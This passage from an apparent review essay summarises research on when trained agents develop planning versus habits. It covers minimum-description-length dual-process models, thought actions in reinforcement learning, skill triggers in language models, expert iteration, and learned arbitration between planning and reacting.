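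*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* gives an even clearer example. Its version of the theorem also covers agents that act partly at random, provided they achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. In the proof for agents that can't see the full state, the best policy makes one informed choice between bets at the start and then moves at random, which eventually produces all the attempts it needs because there is no deadline. The agent has to know which bet is better, but it never has to plan a route. The paper notes that a penalty for taking longer could make this result false. Such a penalty would also give the agent a reason to find short routes, and search is useful for finding them.

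The same paper shows that the environment can be recovered from goals with only two alternatives each. The number of these goals still grows exponentially with their length, so an agent that handled all of them would be under heavy pressure to compress its responses. Search is one way to do that, but the theorem doesn't rule out others.

A stronger theorem would have to connect good performance with the procedure that produces it. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes one that John Wentworth hoped to prove. It would show that a system that can steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains both a world model and a search process. When the post appeared, he had not proved it, and Thomas Kwa had offered a prize for the result.

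## How pressure for simple policies produces habits

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a bias towards simple solutions should favour search, because a method for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues penalised complexity in one part of an agent, and that part learned habits instead.

### Describing behaviour in as few bits as possible

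Their account starts from the *minimum description length* principle, a rule for choosing between models of data. The best model M of data D minimises L(M) + L(D | M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to correct its errors. A more detailed model makes fewer errors but takes more bits to write down.

Moskovitz and colleagues treat the agent's own behaviour as the data. A *control policy*, π, chooses the actions, and a simpler *default policy*, π₀, serves as a model of it. Training maximises

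E[R] − λ [ L(π₀) + L(π | π₀) ]

The first term is the expected reward, and λ sets how much reward the agent will give up for a shorter description of its behaviour.

L(π | π₀) is the penalty for deviating from the default. The researchers measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits needed to describe the control policy's actions to someone who expects the default's. If the default turns left nine times in ten, the penalty is 0.15 bits per turn for a control policy that always turns left and 3.3 bits for one that always turns right.

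L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy, which the researchers control by adding noise to its network's weights. For each weight, the network learns an average and a noise level, and it draws a new value after every episode. A weight with an average of 2 and 10% noise usually falls between 1.8 and 2.2. With 100% noise, it usually falls between 0 and 4, which is too variable for the rest of the network to depend on. Noisy weights carry less information, and the training penalty, known as *variational dropout*, raises the noise. A weight therefore stays precise only if its precision helps the default match the control policy.

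In practice, the researchers weighted deviation and complexity separately, usually by 0.1 and 1. They needed separate weights because the noise is only a stand-in for the length of the shortest program that would produce the behaviour.

### Two networks with the same inputs

The control and default policies are recurrent networks of the same size, and both receive the current observation, the last action and the last reward. The control network learns from reward, minus a penalty for deviating from the default network. The default network learns to imitate the control network, subject to a penalty on its complexity. The control network always chooses the action, so no arbiter is needed to choose between the two. The default network influences behaviour only by penalising some actions more than others.

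Suppose an agent comes to a junction 100 times. A cue tells it where the goal is, which is to the left 90 times and to the right 10 times. The control policy always turns the correct way. With invented figures for complexity, three possible defaults compare as follows:

| Default policy | Complexity (bits) | Deviation (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ignores the cue, turns left 90% of the time | 20 | 47 | 67 |
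| Turns either way with equal probability | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The shortest description uses a default policy that habitually turns left, which the control policy overrides when the goal is on the right. Over 1,000 visits, however, a default that followed the cue would be best, with a total of 100 bits compared with 489 and 1,000 for the other two. In the networks, the weights on the two costs determine which of these solutions training favours.

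Moskovitz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained their agents with different complexity weights and added the default policy's complexity to the control policy's deviation from it. With a low weight, the default matched the control policy closely but was complex. With a very high weight, it chose almost at random, so the control policy had to deviate from it often. The total was U-shaped in all four tasks they examined, and lowest at a weight of 1. They propose that the brain's control and habit systems strike the same balance. But training the default network with a weight of 1 minimises exactly this total, so the location of the minimum mainly confirms that the training worked.

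### A frequent goal and a rare one

In the clearest simulation, the agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms. A cue gave the location of the reward, which was the top left corner in 90% of episodes and the bottom right in the rest. After 30,000 episodes, the agent could reach either corner from any starting square. The researchers then removed the control network and let the default network act alone. The agent now went to the top left regardless of the cue. They compare the agent to patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, who often went to familiar places when asked to find new ones.

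The two networks started with the same structure and inputs, so the difference came from their training. The control network became sensitive to the goal, but this doesn't show that it was searching. With two goals and roughly 100 open squares, about 200 stored responses would have been enough.

### The two-step task

The result was less clear in the two-step task. The researchers used the version described earlier, in which a cue announces reversals. A planner has to combine the cue with the outcome of the last trial, while a network that ignores the cue can follow a simpler rule. In the clearest case, the control network's choices looked like a planner's and the default network's looked model-free. Removing the control network made the agent's choices less like a planner's.

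That case used a complexity weight of 100, while the researchers' other main simulations used 1. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, the journal version of the paper, says that the clean split arises under "certain carefully-chosen parameterizations". Most of the 54 combinations of settings the researchers tried produced mixtures. Either pattern could appear in either network. A weight of 100 is far from the lowest point of the U-shaped curve for this task, so the clean split doesn't correspond to the shortest description of the agent's behaviour.

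### Why longer training makes the agent inflexible

The researchers also simulated contingency degradation. The agent chose between pressing a lever, which gave a reward of 1 half the time, and leisure, which always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped giving rewards, and the agent had 750 more trials to adjust. The longer it had trained, the more it still pressed the lever at the end. Removing the default network weakened this effect, just as inactivating the dorsolateral striatum makes overtrained rats more flexible. The simulation differs from the usual test, in which rewards keep coming whether or not the animal presses.

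The objective explains the delay. For a single choice between actions with average rewards r(a), the best control policy satisfies

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^(r(a)/α)

where α is the weight on deviation, here 0.1. If the default initially favours neither action, the control policy presses the lever 98% of the time. The default gradually copies this. Suppose it has reached 99% when the lever stops paying. Leisure now pays 0.1 more than pressing, but the best control policy still presses 97% of the time, because departing from the default costs too much. After shorter training, the default might press only 60% of the time, and the control policy would then drop to 36%. Pressing fades as the default slowly follows the control policy towards leisure.

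The default learns from the agent's choices and not directly from reward, like the value-free habits that Miller and colleagues proposed. In a task with two options whose reward rates drifted, the agent tended to repeat earlier choices whether or not they had been rewarded, as rats do, but an agent without the default network did not.

The lever simulation doesn't establish that the agent was goal-directed, even after short training, because the agent kept updating its weights during the 750 trials and may have relearned quickly rather than planned. The researchers didn't simulate a devaluation test.

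### Which part of the agent has to be simple

These results conflict with Hubinger and colleagues' argument less than they first appear to, because that argument is about pressure for simplicity on a whole network that has to perform well by itself. If that network ignored the goal, it would fail whenever the goal changed, so mild pressure should only affect which goal-using policy it learns. The default network, however, can ignore the goal because the control network handles the exceptions.

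The researchers built in this division by using two networks, having one act and giving the other noisy weights. Training determined what each network learned, but the simulations don't show that a single network would divide itself this way.

The result also depends on which behaviour the default has to summarise. With one frequent goal, it learned the way to that goal. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, had earlier trained an agent on goals scattered across two of the four rooms. Under pressure for simplicity, the default again learned to ignore the goal, and it kept the part of the route that different goals had in common. It typically headed for the nearest door, which was useful on the way to many of the goals. In the doorways, where the right direction depends on the goal, it had almost no preference.

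In a second phase, the researchers moved the goals to the other two rooms. They reset the control network but kept the default. In another experiment, with two possible goals, the second phase reversed the cue, so that it marked the corner without the reward. The table gives each agent's total shortfall in reward compared with an optimal agent, so lower numbers are better:

| Agent | New goals | Reversed cue |
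|---|---|---|
| No default network | 125,000 | 88,000 |
| Default without weight noise | 177,000 | 104,000 |
| Default with the goal hidden by hand | 123,000 | 76,900 |
| Default with weight noise | 108,000 | 51,100 |
| No default; weight noise in the acting network | 148,000 | 82,300 |

The default without weight noise had copied behaviour specific to the old goals, which slowed learning about the new ones. The default with weight noise did much better. With new goals, its advantage over having no default was only 17,000, less than the standard error of either figure. With the reversed cue, the advantage was about twice the standard error of either figure. The last agent is closest to the case Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because the penalty applied to the network that acted. This agent learned no faster about new goals than an unpenalised network. But the reset had erased whatever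 it learned in the first phase, so the experiment couldn't show whether the penalty had produced a general method for reaching goals.

### Simplicity pressure on a single network

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about single networks in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on varying numbers of related tasks. In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The network received a sequence of balls from one urn and had to predict the next. It could memorise the mix in every training urn and identify which urn the balls came from, or it could predict from the colours in the sequence so far, a method that works for any urn.

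Networks trained on few urns ended up memorising them, while those trained on many used the general method. The researchers modelled the odds of memorising as

log odds = cN¹⁻ᵃ (L_G − L_M) − log 2 · (K_Mᵇ − K_Gᵇ)

N is the amount of training, L_G and L_M are the prediction losses of the general and memorising methods, and K_G and K_M are their complexities. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the model to the networks' outputs. The first term measures how much better memorising predicts the training urns, and it gains weight as training continues. The second term measures the extra complexity of memorising, which grows with the number of urns because the list gets longer.

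The model fitted the networks closely. It also explains why some networks started with the general method and later switched to memorising. Keramati and colleagues' agent shifted in the same direction, from planning to habit. Wider networks memorised more, as if they were penalised less for complexity.

As in the storage example, a greater variety of tasks made the general method the simpler one. However, that method only counts colours and does not compare candidate plans, so the experiment shows that simplicity can favour generality, but not that it favours search. Binz and colleagues found that simplicity can favour a cruder rule even when there is only one network. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes their experiment, in which a network chose between two options using several features whose order of importance was known. The network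 relied on one feature when weight noise penalised complexity, but weighed the features more evenly and chose more accurately when the penalty was removed.

### Compressing sequences, goals and world models

Later studies have examined pressure for simplicity without a second network. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalized a model-free learner for behaving differently in different states. A high penalty made the learner act more uniformly across states, while a moderate penalty helped it adapt when the environment changed. The learner had no planner, so the results are little evidence about whether pressure for simplicity would favour planning over habit.

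The penalty can also apply to sequences of actions. Saanum et al. (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, rewarded agents for using simple sequences, and the agents could then act without observing their surroundings at each step. An agent acting this way can't respond to a change in the goal until it next observes its surroundings.

Evaluation can become automatic too. In the experiments in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025), people had to compare each outcome with their current goal to know whether it was good. When the goals were stable and simple enough to hold in working memory, people learned a fixed link between outcomes and values. An agent could still plan with these stored values, but it might be slow to notice that its goal had changed.

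Moskovitz and colleagues name the world model as another obvious candidate for compression, but they did not test it. A simpler world model would make planning less accurate without necessarily replacing it with habit. Some evidence suggests that people combine planning with simpler policies. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, the models that best explained people's choices included both planning and a limit on policy complexity. As the environment became more random, people's choices depended less on small differences in the values they had calculated.

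## When reinforcement learning selects extra thinking

Thinking delays reward, so training should discourage it even when the agent is under no pressure to be simple. Yet language models trained by model-free reinforcement learning often write pages of working before they answer, even though the working itself earns no reward. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) try to explain when training should produce this behaviour, in language models or any other agent.

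A Markov decision process is a task defined by states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Hanna and Corrado's *thought Markov decision process* adds a thought state, τ, and a set of thought actions. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. Ordinary actions affect only the environment, while thought actions change only τ and earn no reward. When a language model solves a maths problem, for example, the working consists of thought actions, and the answer that the grader checks consists of ordinary ones.

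The policy depends on both the environment's state and the thought state, so each thought state has its own set of responses to the environment, which we can call a sub-policy.

### Why an optimal policy never thinks

Suppose an optimal policy took k thought actions in some situation before acting. The environment would not change during the thoughts, so every later reward would arrive k steps late and be worth only γᵏ times as much. The agent could earn more by skipping the thoughts and acting from the start as it would have acted after them, so the policy was not optimal. Thinking forever is no better, because it earns no reward.

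This proof requires that rewards are never negative, since an agent facing an unavoidable penalty could put it off by thinking forever. It also requires that the agent can reach some positive reward from every state, since otherwise it might have no reason to prefer acting to thinking. For simplicity, Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought has one certain result and causes as much delay as an ordinary action. If thinking were k times faster, the discount for each thought would be γ^(1/k), so a thought would still reduce the value of later rewards, but by less.

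The environment must also stay unchanged while the agent thinks. This assumption is reasonable for a board game but not for driving, where a pause could cause a crash, or could help simply because the traffic clears.

### Why training can still select thinking

An agent in training doesn't yet have the optimal policy, and a thought may lead it to better behaviour. Hanna and Corrado analyse this with *policy iteration*, which repeatedly calculates the value of the current policy in every state, then changes the policy to choose whichever action looks best in each state given those values. Most model-free algorithms do something similar, using estimates from experience.

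Let v(s, τ) be the value of following the current policy from environment state s and thought state τ. A thought that changes τ to τ′ is worth γv(s, τ′), because it earns nothing itself and delays everything else by one step. Policy iteration selects the thought if, for every ordinary action a,

γv(s, τ′) > r(s, a) + γE[v(s′, τ)]

For the ordinary action the agent takes now, the right-hand side is v(s, τ), so the thought must lead to a sub-policy worth more than 1/γ times the current one. With γ = 0.9, that means at least 11% more. Even that may not be enough, because a different ordinary action could be better still. If the agent takes several thoughts in a row, each must bring a further improvement, and it stops thinking when the next improvement would not make up for the delay.

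The agent gains by thinking only if it already has a better sub-policy to switch to. If every thought state produced the same responses, thinking would only waste time.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with ten positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. There are two thought states. The initial policy always moves left in τ₀ and always moves right in τ₁, so the agent already has the right skill but doesn't use it when it starts in τ₀. To work out the values, suppose that reaching the goal earns 1, that γ is 0.9, and that the agent keeps its old action when two are equally good. The table gives its choice in τ₀, and the value of that choice, at three distances from the goal:

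| Steps from goal | Before training | After 1 iteration | After 4 iterations | After 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left, 0 | Right, 1 | Right, 1 | Right, 1 |
| 4 | Left, 0 | Think, 0.66 | Right, 0.73 | Right, 0.73 |
| 9 | Left, 0 | Think, 0.39 | Think, 0.39 | Right, 0.43 |

When the agent is four steps from the goal, moving right looks worthless at first because the agent would turn back at the next position. Switching to τ₁ takes one step but gets the agent to the goal, so after one iteration it thinks everywhere except next to the goal. Each further iteration adds one position from which it moves right without thinking. By the fourth iteration, it moves right from all three positions nearest the goal, so moving right from four steps away is worth 0.73, more than thinking. After nine iterations, it no longer thinks at any position.

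Policy iteration calculates values exactly, whereas a real agent first has to find the reward by chance. Thoughts can help with this too. Suppose the usual sub-policy has at least a 1% chance of finding the goal, another has at least a 40% chance, and the agent takes the thought that leads to the better one at least 10% of the time. The guaranteed chance of success rises from 1% to 4% (10% of 40%). Hanna and Corrado prove that, in tasks with a goal and no randomness, such an increase lowers an upper bound on how hard the task is to learn. If the agent took the helpful thought only 1% of the time, the same calculation would give 0.4%, which is below the original 1%, so the proof would not guarantee a benefit.

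### When the network is too small

The optimality proof assumes that an agent can always copy the response it would have given after thinking. A real network might not be able to do this, because it has too little memory to store the response or too few layers to compute it in one pass.

Suppose a network answers a question correctly 96% of the time after 50 steps of thought. With γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the value of a correct answer to 0.61, so the expected value of thinking is 0.58. If no setting of the network's weights could make it answer correctly more than 58% of the time without thinking, its best possible policy would include thinking, however long it trained. The theorem therefore doesn't hold for networks of limited size. Hanna and Corrado leave the question of bounded capacity open, but suggest that thinking could help a limited agent reuse its skills on tasks it has forgotten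 or never seen.

### Adding five numbers

To see whether language models meet the theory's main condition, Hanna and Corrado tested eleven of them on sums of five four-digit numbers. In one version, the prompt gave the sum and the model had to answer immediately. In the other, the researchers added the partial sums to the prompt. For 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, these were 8599, 13536 and 20018, each followed by the numbers still to be added. All eleven models did better with the partial sums, including these six:

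| Model | Correct without partial sums | Correct with partial sums |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5% | 85.2% |

The models could evidently use a helpful thought state once they were in it. But the researchers had already done most of the arithmetic, and the models only had to add 20018 and 6850. The experiment doesn't show how often the models would write correct partial sums by themselves, and the researchers didn't train them further to see whether they would learn to.

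### Triggering skills in a gridworld

A second experiment did include training. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid and could also output the letters A, B and C, which had no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado first trained a small transformer to imitate a player who occasionally chose a letter at random. The player headed for the bottom right corner after A and the top left corner after B. The transformer's input included its own earlier outputs, so producing a letter could change what it did next.

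The agent then had to learn a new task by reinforcement learning: visit the bottom right corner and then the top left. It received a reward of 1 for completing both parts and nothing otherwise. The researchers compared four agents. Two had the earlier training and two did not, and in each pair one agent could output letters.

Only the pretrained agent with letters learned quickly. Neither agent that started from scratch learned the task, because random movement rarely earned the reward. The pretrained agent without letters also learned, but took many more rounds of training. Hanna and Corrado were surprised that it learned at all, and found that its own movements could trigger its old skills. For example, after two or three moves down, it tended to carry on to the bottom right. The letters therefore made the old skills much easier to trigger, though they weren't essential.

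The successful agent output letters on about 30% of its steps at first, and this share settled at about 15%. The researchers watched a trained agent output A, go to the bottom right, output B and go to the top left. Unlike the agent in the ten-position example, it was still thinking when training ended. Its two thoughts took up only two of the roughly 14 steps in an episode, so removing them would have improved its performance only slightly.

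### Prior skills in language models

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) tested more directly whether the starting policy matters. It compared two language models of similar size, both trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and abandoned failed attempts much more often than Llama did.

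The researchers then gave Llama examples of these behaviours before its reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples that contained the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked equally well. Examples with empty or meaningless working did not help, so extra time to think did not help a model that could not use it well.

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly makes use of skills the model already has. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) nudged base models towards particular kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result, at moments chosen with the help of a version trained to reason. This closed about 76% of the performance gap when the trained version had learned by reinforcement, but only 11% when it had learned by imitating another model's solutions. Imitation seems to have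 taught it new kinds of step.

A very small cue can trigger a skill. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made a model that had not been through reinforcement learning begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also made the model much more likely to begin this way. Like the letters in the gridworld, the word works because of what followed it in earlier training, so another word can take its place. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the original training data, a model trained on the edited data scored 37% with "Chicken" in the opening, compared with 2% for one trained on the unedited data.

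On harder problems, such as competition maths, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that starting with "Alright" gave a model only 35% of the improvement that reinforcement learning brought. Using the trained model's preferred word wherever the two models disagreed, at about 4% of positions, gave the original model 90.5% of the improvement. Reinforcement learning had therefore also taught the model what to do at many later points in the solution. The experiment doesn't show whether these later choices trigger skills the model already had or reflect new ones.

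Training can bring back a skill that the prompt is meant to switch off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that could answer with or without thinking first, and trained it only in the non-thinking mode. Its accuracy in that mode rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model when allowed to think. Part of the network's internal activity differed between the two modes. Resetting that part to its original values removed 75% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from partly reactivating the thinking mode.

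### Learning when to imagine a route

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to weigh the time spent thinking against the time left to act, which none of the previous experiments required. The network had 20 seconds to collect as many rewards as possible in a four-by-four maze with a hidden goal. Each time it reached the goal, it started again from a random square and had to return. The walls and the goal changed between episodes. There were about 270 million possible mazes and only 8 million training episodes, so most mazes in the tests were new to the network.

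At each step, the network could move, which took 400 milliseconds, or perform a *rollout*, which took 120. In a rollout, it chose up to eight moves using its own policy while a learned world model predicted where each would lead. It then received as input the list of moves and whether they had reached the predicted goal. The rollout changed the network's memory but not its position in the maze, so it was a thought action in Hanna and Corrado's sense. The researchers built in the rollout procedure, but the network had to learn when to perform a rollout and how to use the result.

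A rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a move, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more time than that on average. After training, rollouts made up about 30% of the network's steps, or roughly 11% of its time. The network collected fewer rewards when the researchers prevented rollouts, and also when they kept the number the same but shuffled the timing. A rollout that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the rollout's first move, and one that failed made it less likely. When the researchers forced the network to do more rollouts before setting off, it needed fewer moves to reach the goal. This effect was much weaker if they withheld the rollouts' results from the network, so the benefit came mainly from the routes rather than extra processing.

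Unlike the gridworld agent, this network had no earlier training. It first learned to use rollouts less often than chance, then used them more, and later cut back again. Jensen and colleagues suggest that rollouts became useful only once the network had a good world model and could use the results, and became less necessary as its immediate choices improved. The skills that make thinking worthwhile can therefore develop during the same training, as long as they develop before the thinking that relies on them.

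Smaller networks also did more rollouts than larger ones, even at the same level of performance. This fits the idea that thinking can make up for limited capacity. The researchers suspect that animals rely on thinking more because of limited experience than limited capacity, since learning the best immediate response to every situation would take far too long.

They also compared the network with 94 people doing the same task. They estimated thinking time by subtracting from each person's response time the time that person needed to see the maze and press a key, which they measured in episodes that showed the best route. Both people and networks thought longer when far from the goal and before the first move of a new route. The network's probability of doing a rollout had a correlation of 0.19 with human thinking time in the same situation. Distance to the goal alone had a correlation of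 0.27, and the network's correlation fell to 0.07 after controlling for distance, so the network explains very little of the variation in thinking time that distance doesn't explain.

### Thinking without search

This work adds to the conditions under which training should produce thinking. The network must have useful skills that it doesn't use when it responds immediately, some thought must trigger those skills, and using them must increase reward by more than the delay reduces it. Varied tasks can help by giving the network more skills to trigger, but variety alone doesn't provide the trigger.

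None of these conditions requires a search. The gridworld agent outputs A because reward has made A more likely at the start of an episode, as it might with any other response. The agent doesn't need to predict where A will lead or compare A with B. Choosing to think can itself be a habit, and so can the skill that a thought triggers.

Jensen and colleagues' network comes much closer to searching. It generates a possible route, predicts whether the route reaches the goal, and adjusts its next move accordingly. But the researchers wrote the procedure that generates the routes, and the network learned to use it during training. A network can also search within its layers without taking a thought action. How long an agent thinks is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a search objective that researchers could find and change.

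## How practice turns planning into habit

Jensen and colleagues' network simulated fewer routes late in its training, when its immediate choices had improved. Such choices can improve through *amortisation*, which means storing the results of earlier computation so that later decisions need little or none. Someone who has to multiply 17 by 24 every day soon remembers the answer, 408, and stops working it out. Remembering 408 doesn't tell them what 17 times 25 is, although the method they used to work out 408 would.

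### Fresh computation and stored answers

In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer. *Direct optimisation* works out an answer for the situation at hand, as when a chess program searches the moves available from the current position. *Amortised optimisation* uses many solved examples to train a function, usually a neural network, that goes straight from a situation to an answer.

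With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best answer, while an amortised one would only reproduce the pattern of answers in its examples as accurately as possible. The amortised optimiser also needs many examples. A chess search needs only the rules and a lot of computation, but Millidge expects that a network without search would have to see millions of games.

Once a network is trained, each decision takes very little work. Suppose a search takes one second and the network responds in a thousandth of a second, but collecting the examples and training the network take 150,000 seconds. The network starts to save time overall after slightly more than 150,000 decisions, provided that the situations resemble its training examples.

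The examples can come from the agent's own planning. The agent then forms a habit by copying its plans, much as the value-free habits in Miller and colleagues' model copy the choices of the goal-directed system. Like other habits, this habit doesn't change immediately when an outcome loses its value.

### Expert iteration

A habit formed this way can also improve the planning that produced it. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, turned this into an algorithm called *expert iteration*. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Each round has four steps:

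1. The current network plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. A tree search examines each position by simulating up to 10,000 continuations, and records how often it tried each move. It tries promising moves more often.
3. A new network learns to predict these proportions from the position alone.
4. The new network guides the next search towards moves that it considers likely.

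The proportions contain more information than the search's final choice. If the search tried one move 5,200 times and another 4,700 times, the network learns that the two are almost equally good. A network trained on the proportions predicted the search's choice no more often than one trained only on the chosen moves, but it was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games between them.

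To guide the search, Anthony and colleagues added a term to the score that determines which move the search tries next:

100p / (n + 1)

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the move, and n is the number of times the search has already tried it. If p is 0.5, the term is 50 at first, about 0.5 after 100 tries and 0.05 after 1,000. The rest of the score depends mainly on the move's average result in the simulated games, which is at most 1 if a win counts as 1. The network's habit therefore determines which moves the search tries first, but the simulated results can later outweigh it.

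The first search had no network to guide it. After training on 400,000 of this search's decisions, a network won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. When guided by the same network, the search won 97% of games against the unguided version. The guidance halved the search's speed but was worth it, since an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original. In later rounds, networks comfortably beat the searches of earlier rounds.

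### How much search a trained agent still needs

Expert iteration searches throughout training because the programmer requires it to, but the finished agent may no longer need to. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied this in Hex with about 200 networks trained by AlphaZero, a similar algorithm. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training computation let an agent use about 15 times less computation during play without getting weaker, until its search covered only a single position. Training still takes more computation than a search, because it has to improve the network's moves across all positions, while a search has to find a good move in only one.

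Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, found a similar pattern in other tasks. They studied MuZero, which searches with a learned world model, whereas AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of the game (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They switched off MuZero's search at different stages in eight tasks and scored the results from 0 for an untrained agent to 100 for the full program. Without search after training, the median score was 47 for agents that had looked only one step ahead in training and 90 for agents that had searched throughout it.

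After training, the network's immediate responses therefore already provided most of the benefit of search. The exceptions were Go and a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, where searching after training still helped a lot.

### Training an agent to choose when to plan

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained an agent to decide for itself whether to search. The agent had two ways of acting:

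- *Reacting.* Four neural networks looked at the current situation and combined their outputs to choose one action. They had learned by imitating the planner on half of the tasks, so the other half were unfamiliar to them.
- *Planning.* A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, searched for a good sequence of actions using a perfect world model. The agent could ask for a short, medium or long plan, and then carried out the whole plan before choosing again.

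Every action took one unit of time, and planning k steps ahead took another αk units, with α normally set to 0.5. A ten-step plan therefore took 15 units, ten for the actions and five for the planning. Reacting was quicker if it got the agent equally far in fewer than 15 actions.

A separate network, the arbiter, made the choice. It didn't see the situation itself, because then it too might have failed in unfamiliar situations. Instead, it received the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a score for the reactive networks' uncertainty, along with a short history of these. In tasks with continuous movements, the score measured how much the four networks disagreed. In the others, it was the entropy of their average prediction,

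u = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

where P(a) is the average probability they gave to action a. If all four networks are certain of the same action, u is 0. If two are certain of left and two of right, it is about 0.69. A model-free algorithm then trained the arbiter to reach the goal in as little time as possible.

The table gives the average return, which is the negative of the total time, so a return closer to zero is better. The third column shows the best result from always using plans of one length.

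| Task | Learned arbiter | Always plan | Always react | Arbiter's reactive choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push: push three boxes onto targets | −24.3 | −44.7 | −133.0 | 44% |
| DoorKey: fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | −25.1 | −27.2 | −135.2 | 24% |
| Fetch: move a robot arm around obstacles | −12.2 | −30.0 | −132.4 | 77% |
| Maze: find a route through a grid | −19.3 | −24.5 | −56.2 | 51% |
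| Navigation: steer freely around obstacles | −39.6 | −41.2 | −140.8 | 20% |

The arbiter did best in every task. Its advantage was largest in Box Push and Fetch, and small in DoorKey, where short and medium plans happened to match the stages of the task. The last column counts choices rather than actions, and a single long plan in Box Push could cover 15 actions.

Box Push also shows that a little planning can be worse than none. Always making short plans gave a return of −306.1, compared with −133.0 for always reacting. A five-step search was usually too shallow to find a solution, and a box pushed into the wrong corner could not be moved out.

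Labiosa and Hanna's arbiter combines the two theories of arbitration in animals. Like Daw and colleagues' model, it uses the habit system's uncertainty, and like Keramati and colleagues', it loses time when it plans. The arbiter had to learn from reward how to weigh uncertainty against time, because the researchers didn't program a rule for this. Removing the uncertainty score reduced the average return across the five tasks from −24.1 to −36.8, and removing the history reduced it to −43.5. The losses were concentrated in Box Push and Fetch. In the other tasks, the arbiter could apparently infer from the history and the remaining distance when reacting wasn't working.

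### Familiar tasks, costly planning and noise

The researchers then retrained the arbiter with different proportions of tasks that the reactive networks had learned. As that proportion increased, the proportion of reactive choices rose roughly in step. When all the tasks were familiar, the arbiter stopped planning.

Raising the penalty for planning, α, also led to more reactive choices, even in some unfamiliar situations where the reactive networks chose poorly. The arbiter made fewer plans of every length, but the proportions of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. In Keramati and colleagues' three-stage task, by contrast, time pressure seemed to shorten people's plans.

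The third condition was noise. In the grid tasks, the researchers replaced a fraction of the agent's actions with random ones, and in the continuous tasks they added random variation to its movements. The lowest level of noise, 0.1, raised the proportion of reactive choices from about 45% to 70%, mostly because long plans fell from about 20% of choices to 5%. At 0.3, reactive choices were slightly less common than at 0.1, and short and medium plans were slightly more common.

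The agent carried out each plan without correcting it, so this result doesn't show that noise always favours habit. If one action in ten is random, a 15-step plan has a 21% chance of running without one, compared with 59% for a five-step plan. After a random action, the rest of the plan may no longer fit the agent's position, whereas a reactive agent checks its position before every action. The experiment therefore compared habit with planning, but it also compared responding to each new situation with following a fixed sequence.

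A planner could search again after every action, but under the study's time penalty, searching 15 steps ahead each time would add 7.5 units per action. A more practical agent might search again only when something unexpected happened. Labiosa and Hanna suggest letting the agent interrupt its plans, but they haven't tested this. Until someone does, the result only weakly supports the idea that people plan less in unpredictable tasks because habits cope better with noise. In experiments on such tasks, people could usually see where they had landed before choosing again.

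### Practising until planning stops

In the earlier experiments, the reactive networks had stopped learning before the arbiter started learning. In a final experiment, Labiosa and Hanna let both learn at the same time in Box Push, DoorKey and Maze. Whenever the agent planned, they recorded the situations and the actions the planner chose. They regularly trained the reactive networks on these records to imitate the planner's choices.

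The arbiter planned mostly where the networks were uncertain, so planning produced examples of the situations they had not yet learned. As the networks learned, their uncertainty fell and the arbiter chose them more often. By the end, the agent had stopped planning in all three tasks.

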